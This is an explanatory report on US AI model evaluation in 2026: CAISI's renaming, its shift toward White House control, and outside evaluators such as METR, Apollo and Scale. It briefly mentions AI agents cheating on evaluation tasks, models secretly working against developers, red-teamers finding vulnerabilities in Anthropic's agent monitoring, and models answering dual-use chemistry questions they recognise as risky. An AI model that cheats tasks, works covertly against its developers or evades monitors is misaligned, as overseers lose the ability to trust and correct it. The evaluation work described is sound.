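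Anthropic claimed that other public models could find the same flaws that Fable found. CAISI could have checked at least this disputed point by giving those models the same code, but nobody has published the results of such a test.

That silence makes the episode hard to interpret. Officials may have ignored a test that contradicted them, or the test may have supported the restrictions. A test can measure how much a model would help foreign military intelligence, which was Lutnick's stated worry, but not how likely foreign spies are to get the model. The evidence that CAISI had little influence is therefore stronger than any evidence that officials overruled correct advice from it.

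As in June, CAISI had only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Transformer. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that the Commerce Department was a named participant but CAISI was not. The developers' documentation for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable lists vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately, though its smaller staff would also probably find fewer.

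### A new name and a line to the White House

In late September Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The order's reasoning, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, is that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

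The new name did not change which systems the centre tests. For now, the order defines Super Intelligence as the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The order also gave officials 60 days to work on a possible new definition. A narrower definition could matter more than the name if it led the centre to stop testing some systems.

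A change in who directs the centre would matter much more. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A summary carried by CNA attributes the plan to a White House official. It also cites a senior Commerce official as saying that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to co-manage the centre. That would have been around the time of Burns's removal.

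On 8 November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, cited two unnamed former officials who said the White House arrangement was informal and that CAISSI officials had only recently been asked to follow it. According to both reports, control was moving towards the White House, but the second does not specify how many people were involved or which office they would answer to. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

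No published order appears to make the change. In late November NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still described a centre that works with NIST and coordinates with the science adviser's office, among others. Coordinating with an office is different from taking instructions from it. The gap between the public record and the press reports runs through most of the year:

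| | On the public record | According to unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| April | Burns left after four days | The White House made him resign |
| May | An announcement about testing agreements disappeared from the website | White House officials ordered its removal |
| June | The executive order gave the lead to the Treasury, NSA and CISA | Officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments |
| October and November | The centre was part of NIST, with NIST's director as acting head | Senior staff were to answer to White House offices |

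White House advisers can still direct the centre without legal power over it if the commerce secretary agrees, and employees who saw one director leave after four days have a reason to cooperate. Such an informal arrangement is harder to contest than a formal one because no document sets out what the advisers may decide. Three officials would also make up between a tenth and a sixth of the centre's staff, on the earlier estimates.

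### Is the White House the right place for it?

The White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department led to the change. The events of June support this argument. The White House was already making the important decisions, so testers who work there are more likely to be heard before a decision than testers who meet the company afterwards. A single office could also stop agencies from testing the same model twice.

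But Cairncross's office had been in charge of coordination before, and officials at several agencies blamed it for leaving them without guidance on Mythos in the spring. Moving the testers closer to that office will help only if the office has become better at telling agencies what it wants.

Secrecy is another argument for the move. A report that explained how a model breaks into a power company's network would be dangerous to publish, and a civilian centre used to sharing its work might misjudge what an enemy could learn from it. That danger justifies withholding the method and the details of the flaws, but it's a much weaker reason to withhold the model's score or the fact that a test took place.

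Some supporters also told AP that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. This is plausible only up to a point, because legislators who distrust the new arrangement may be less willing to fund it.

Critics worry that officials could change or soften findings to please AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP that she wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to carry out policy. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI result. But outsiders could previously compare CAISI's published results with those of developers and other evaluators, and they can't do that with unpublished reports. The case for publishing at least a summary is therefore stronger if White House advisers direct the tests.

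The Commerce Department is not neutral. The president can dismiss its secretary at any time, and Lutnick changed the centre's name and focus in 2025. The department's main job is to promote business, which some members of Congress think conflicts with finding faults in American products. They have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, Defense or State Department, according to Transformer.

AI companies have their own interests in who directs the testing. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to keep its role and receive more resources. OpenAI knows CAISI's staff. CAISI cannot delay a release, but analysts told the Journal that companies might fear delays if security officials judged their models risky. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, warned that excessive testing would slow deployment whoever was in charge.

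### Letters, bills and the next Congress

The first public challenge from Congress came from the president's party. In a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted that the NSA should take part in testing and wanted it to work with CAISI. He argued mainly from competition with China, saying that CAISI's reports had warned American companies about security flaws in DeepSeek's models and that its research helped private evaluators improve their own tests.

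CAISI published the GLM-5.2 assessment three weeks later. It was the kind of report Budd had asked for, but no evidence links it to his letter. AP reported that members of Congress were asking again in August why the reports had stopped.

Several bills would give the centre a firmer legal basis. The House science committee's bill would also order a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The act would also have the centre license independent organisations to audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

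A law would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre or quietly hand its duties to another agency. It would not by itself stop a president from removing a director, or an adviser from deciding which model the staff test first. To limit this control, Congress would need more specific rules, such as requiring a public summary of every evaluation within a set time and an explanation to its committees whenever officials withhold one. It could attach a similar condition to the centre's yearly appropriation.

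The Congress elected in November will have more reason to try. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. From January their committee chairs can call hearings and issue subpoenas, and they have promised to investigate the ties between the White House and the technology industry. They could ask for the June instruction, if it exists in writing, and for the terms on which CAISSI's staff now work. Kratsios testified to the House science committee in July, so moving the staff to his office would not shield them from questions in Congress.

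Changing the law will be harder. Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 they usually need to pass a bill in the Senate. If every member votes, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto. Any bill not passed by early January, including the House science committee's, expires with the old Congress and must be reintroduced.

The new majority has not yet decided who will lead its work on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel, but some future committee leaders oppose one because it would take issues away from their committees. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with co-chairs from both parties and more than two dozen members, plans to help write bills and to look into the causes of AI incidents.

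In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend policies on cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards. If the 120 days began when he announced the force, its recommendations are due around the start of February, about a month after the new Congress meets. The force could recommend that the White House keep control of the testing centre or that control pass to yet another office.

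## Evaluators outside government

A small group of nonprofits and companies also tests frontier models. These outside evaluators have no legal power over developers, so, like CAISI and AISI, they can test an unreleased model only with its developer's consent. In September 2026 the largest American developers promised to give more of them access. By then the best-known evaluator had plenty of money but didn't have enough staff or hard enough tests.

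### Who the evaluators are and what they need

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures what AI agents can do on their own and studies whether developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research tests whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and SecureBio specialises in biological dangers. Among the companies, Scale AI builds tests for governments and businesses, while LMArena compares models using the preferences of millions of users.

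METR is funded mainly by donations. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, nearly five times CAISI's annual budget. METR also gets money from AISI and has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. METR states in its account of its funding that it has taken no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use "significant free tokens" from the companies, which would otherwise charge for running their models.

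LMArena sells evaluations to AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, and in December 2025 its sales were running at more than $30 million a year, according to a company announcement (LMArena, 2026).

However it is funded, an evaluator needs time with the model, enough access to test it properly, free or affordable computing, and permission to publish. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without safeguards), a technical guide, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR could also read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement and had to get its published account approved by OpenAI's communications and legal team, which has an interest in how outsiders describe a new product.

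METR had better terms for its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models. According to METR, the companies could decide which confidential evidence it published but had no editorial control.

METR has criticized Anthropic's work despite depending on access. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other things, METR objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before.

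### How METR's tests ran short

METR's best-known measurement is the *time horizon*. METR records how long human experts take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success on a task from the time a human needs. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the agent succeeds on half of the tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in far less time.

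A simplified version of such a curve is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *t*/*h*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time and *h* is the horizon. Suppose a test has 31 tasks that each take a person eight hours. An agent with a four-hour horizon should complete about 10 of them, and one with an eight-hour horizon about 15 or 16. That difference is easy to see. But an agent with a 66-hour horizon should complete about 28, and one with a 132-hour horizon about 29. The second agent's horizon is twice as long, yet luck could easily hide the difference in their scores.

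The January 2026 version of METR's test suite had 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR had measured how long people took on just five of those 31 and had estimated the rest.

In February METR estimated the task-completion time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could not find the limit of its abilities. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That summer, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still had no figures for several newer models, including GPT-5.5, and cited limited capacity as a reason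 for skipping some releases.

A new version followed on 20 November with METR's latest results, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report in The Information relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The update therefore increased the length of task that METR can measure, at least for tasks whose answers a computer can check.

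The models did worse on the other tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Evaluators therefore can't yet solve their shortage of tests by having models write new ones.

In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin objects to the whole method, arguing that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed them on a small, biased sample of people. METR accepts that its tasks are tidier than real work, and it has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole. The criticism is strong against predictions from the chart of when AI will replace office workers, but weaker for hacking, because an attacker either gets into the computer or doesn't.

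### Why longer tests cost more

Each of METR's long tasks has to be one connected piece of work. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. The instructions must make sense to someone new to the project, and a program has to be able to score the result. METR also keeps many tasks private so that models can't learn the answers in training.

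Then people have to do the task. Suppose METR pays three experts $100 an hour to complete each one:

| Length of task | Pay for three experts | Working time for each expert |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $2,400 | 1 day |
| 64 hours | $19,200 | 8 days |
| 512 hours | $153,600 | About 13 weeks |

On METR's earlier chart, the horizon of the best models doubled about every four months, or eightfold each year. If that continues, each row of the table shows the kind of task METR will need a year after the row above. Four months after the last row, METR would need tasks that take an expert about 26 weeks. By the time the expert finished one, the horizon would have more than doubled again. METR can instead estimate how long experts would take, as it did for most of its long tasks in January, but the accuracy of the horizon then depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

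Running the tests costs money too. METR typically runs each task six times, for about a thousand runs in all. Staff then look for runs in which the agent cheated, and several people check the suspicious ones. In theory the computing takes about a day, but the whole evaluation takes at least one or two weeks.

On the assumptions used earlier for CAISI, a thousand runs would cost $1.25 million at Mythos Preview's prices. METR avoids much of that cost because it gets free tokens, but an evaluator without them would struggle to pay. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant for computing in July 2026, which would cover less than half of the thousand runs. Cheaper runs could miss dangerous abilities, as AISI warned.

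METR still has more trouble finding talented people than finding money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that its founder, Beth Barnes, described this hiring difficulty to Business Insider. METR had around 35 employees and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, about three times the highest salary in NIST's plan for CAISI. Barnes has explained elsewhere that METR competes with AI developers for staff because the developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. Someone who understands those details can usually get a job at a developer.

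### A chemistry test built with CAISI

An agency that has too few staff can work with a company that has enough. On 28 October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a test of what models know about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. It was the first product of an agreement with CAISI announced 20 months earlier. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale asked which national security subject to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

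Experts wrote DualChem's 600 questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. The questions are realistic but ambiguous in purpose, such as how to carry out a synthesis that could produce either a useful material or a dangerous one. Earlier tests used openly harmful requests.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models typically answered about half (300) correctly, and the best answered about 67% (roughly 400). The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was differed significantly from the experts'. Even when a model identified that a question might be dual-use, it usually answered. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

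These are Scale's own results. They are decent evidence that models' refusals don't match how dangerous the question is, but weaker evidence of *uplift*, the help a model gives someone beyond what that person already knows. Measuring uplift would require comparing beginners with and without the model. A model that gets a third of the questions wrong might mislead a beginner at the crucial step or supply the only step the beginner was missing.

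CAISI gained a test on a subject it cares about without hiring people to build it. The agreement is a cooperative research and development agreement, which allows a US government laboratory to contribute staff and facilities but no money to its partner, so Scale presumably covered its own costs. The questions are also new and unpublished, so a good score is less likely to mean that a model has memorised the answers. The public benefited too, because Scale reported results when CAISI had published no new model evaluation for three months.

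In exchange, CAISI relies on Scale, which also builds evaluation systems for the private sector and so may want to do business with companies whose models it scores. Meta, which makes frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Anyone who knows the questions could train a model to do well on them. There is no public evidence that Scale has shared the questions or favoured anyone, but CAISI could reduce the risk by writing some questions that Scale never sees and repeating a sample of the tests itself.

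Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company could easily build similar tests "across any domains" the government cares about. That would be quicker than waiting for Congress to settle CAISI's budget. If CAISI accepted, it would still need enough experts of its own to judge the tests' quality.

### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

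State laws add to the demand for auditors. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. California will keep a register of auditors, which can help developers find an auditor but doesn't train new ones.

Evaluators inside a company can notice problems that they would miss if they only tested models just before release. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July happened during testing, so a check just before release would have come too late. METR had argued in January 2025 that models could be dangerous before the public used them.

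Anthropic moved first. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
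| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

Customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models remain off limits to METR. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what was redacted.

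Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though the company admits the comparison isn't perfect. Bank examiners can rely on the law, and there are more of them. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents.

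A few people can find important faults, though Krell is right that six can't check everything. In March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had done the same at OpenAI. Small teams are much better at finding flaws in a safeguard than at assuring anyone that it has none.

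Staff numbers limit how far this approach can spread. METR employed 35 people when it last gave a figure, and sending six to each of the accord's six signatories would take 36.

### OpenAI's agreements and the right to redact

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
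|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with nothing published about internal-only models |
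| Goodfire | The internal workings of models in training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

The evaluators will see material that outsiders rarely get, including unreleased models and training data. But they will have much less access than an employee. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and the company limits whom they can talk to. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than METR proposed.

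Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI from errors and gossip, but weakens one of the main reasons for working on site.

Outside evaluators may find it difficult to get developers' staff to speak openly. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for violating its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, their former colleagues have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

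Developers have good reasons to protect some information. An evaluator that works with several of them could pass one company's methods to another, even by accident. METR keeps its team at Anthropic separate from its other staff for this reason. Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believed the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive.

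METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research was an early test of the right to redact. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). It noted that some of the findings that most shaped its conclusions about risk were redacted. Zvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted parts included the analysis of what might slow progress down. Anthropic kept its promise not to veto findings, even though the conclusion was alarming, but readers could not check part of the reasoning for themselves.

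### Who should pay?

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC, "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money." METR's fundraising suggests that good evaluators can find money for now, but where the money comes from affects whether people believe them.

The simplest way to fund an outside evaluation is for the developer to pay, since it profits from the model and can afford it. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it through Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Anthropic's conditions for an evaluator include owning no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially. Accenture is too big to depend on one client, but its staff still have a reason not to upset a partner. A group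 of evaluators proposed in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer, which would remove the largest conflict of interest. The evaluator might still go easy on the developer to win the next contract, unless someone other than the developer chose the evaluator or the contract ran for a fixed term.

Evaluators funded by philanthropy don't need developers to pay them as clients. METR's donors don't sell the models it tests, and METR refuses money from people who work for frontier developers. However, donors who give because they fear AI may prefer alarming results, and an evaluator that depends on one large donor could lose most of its income at once. METR names many of its supporters and promises to disclose any remaining conflicts in its reports. Relying on free tokens from developers is a harder problem, because a developer can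 stop providing them. A donor could fix this by paying for the tokens, but if an evaluation costs $1.25 million, even $71 million would not last long.

A levy would make developers pay for evaluations without letting them choose their evaluators, which a separate body could assign. A levy of 0.1% on the roughly $50 billion OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026 would raise $50 million, more than three times CAISI's budget. Companies would lobby over the rate and over who ran the body, and the body would have a mild interest in the industry's growth because its income would rise with the companies' spending. A legislature could remove that interest by setting the total first and then dividing it among the companies.

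The state can also pay for evaluations directly, as it does through AISI, CAISI and the AI Office's contracts. Public money doesn't depend on a company's or donor's goodwill, and it can come with security clearances and a legal right of access. But ministers may want a developer's investment, and officials can discourage publication, as White House staff reportedly did at CAISI. Grants that last several years and require a public summary of each evaluation would make such interference harder.

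Whoever pays, a developer can still refuse to let an evaluator in unless a law requires it to.
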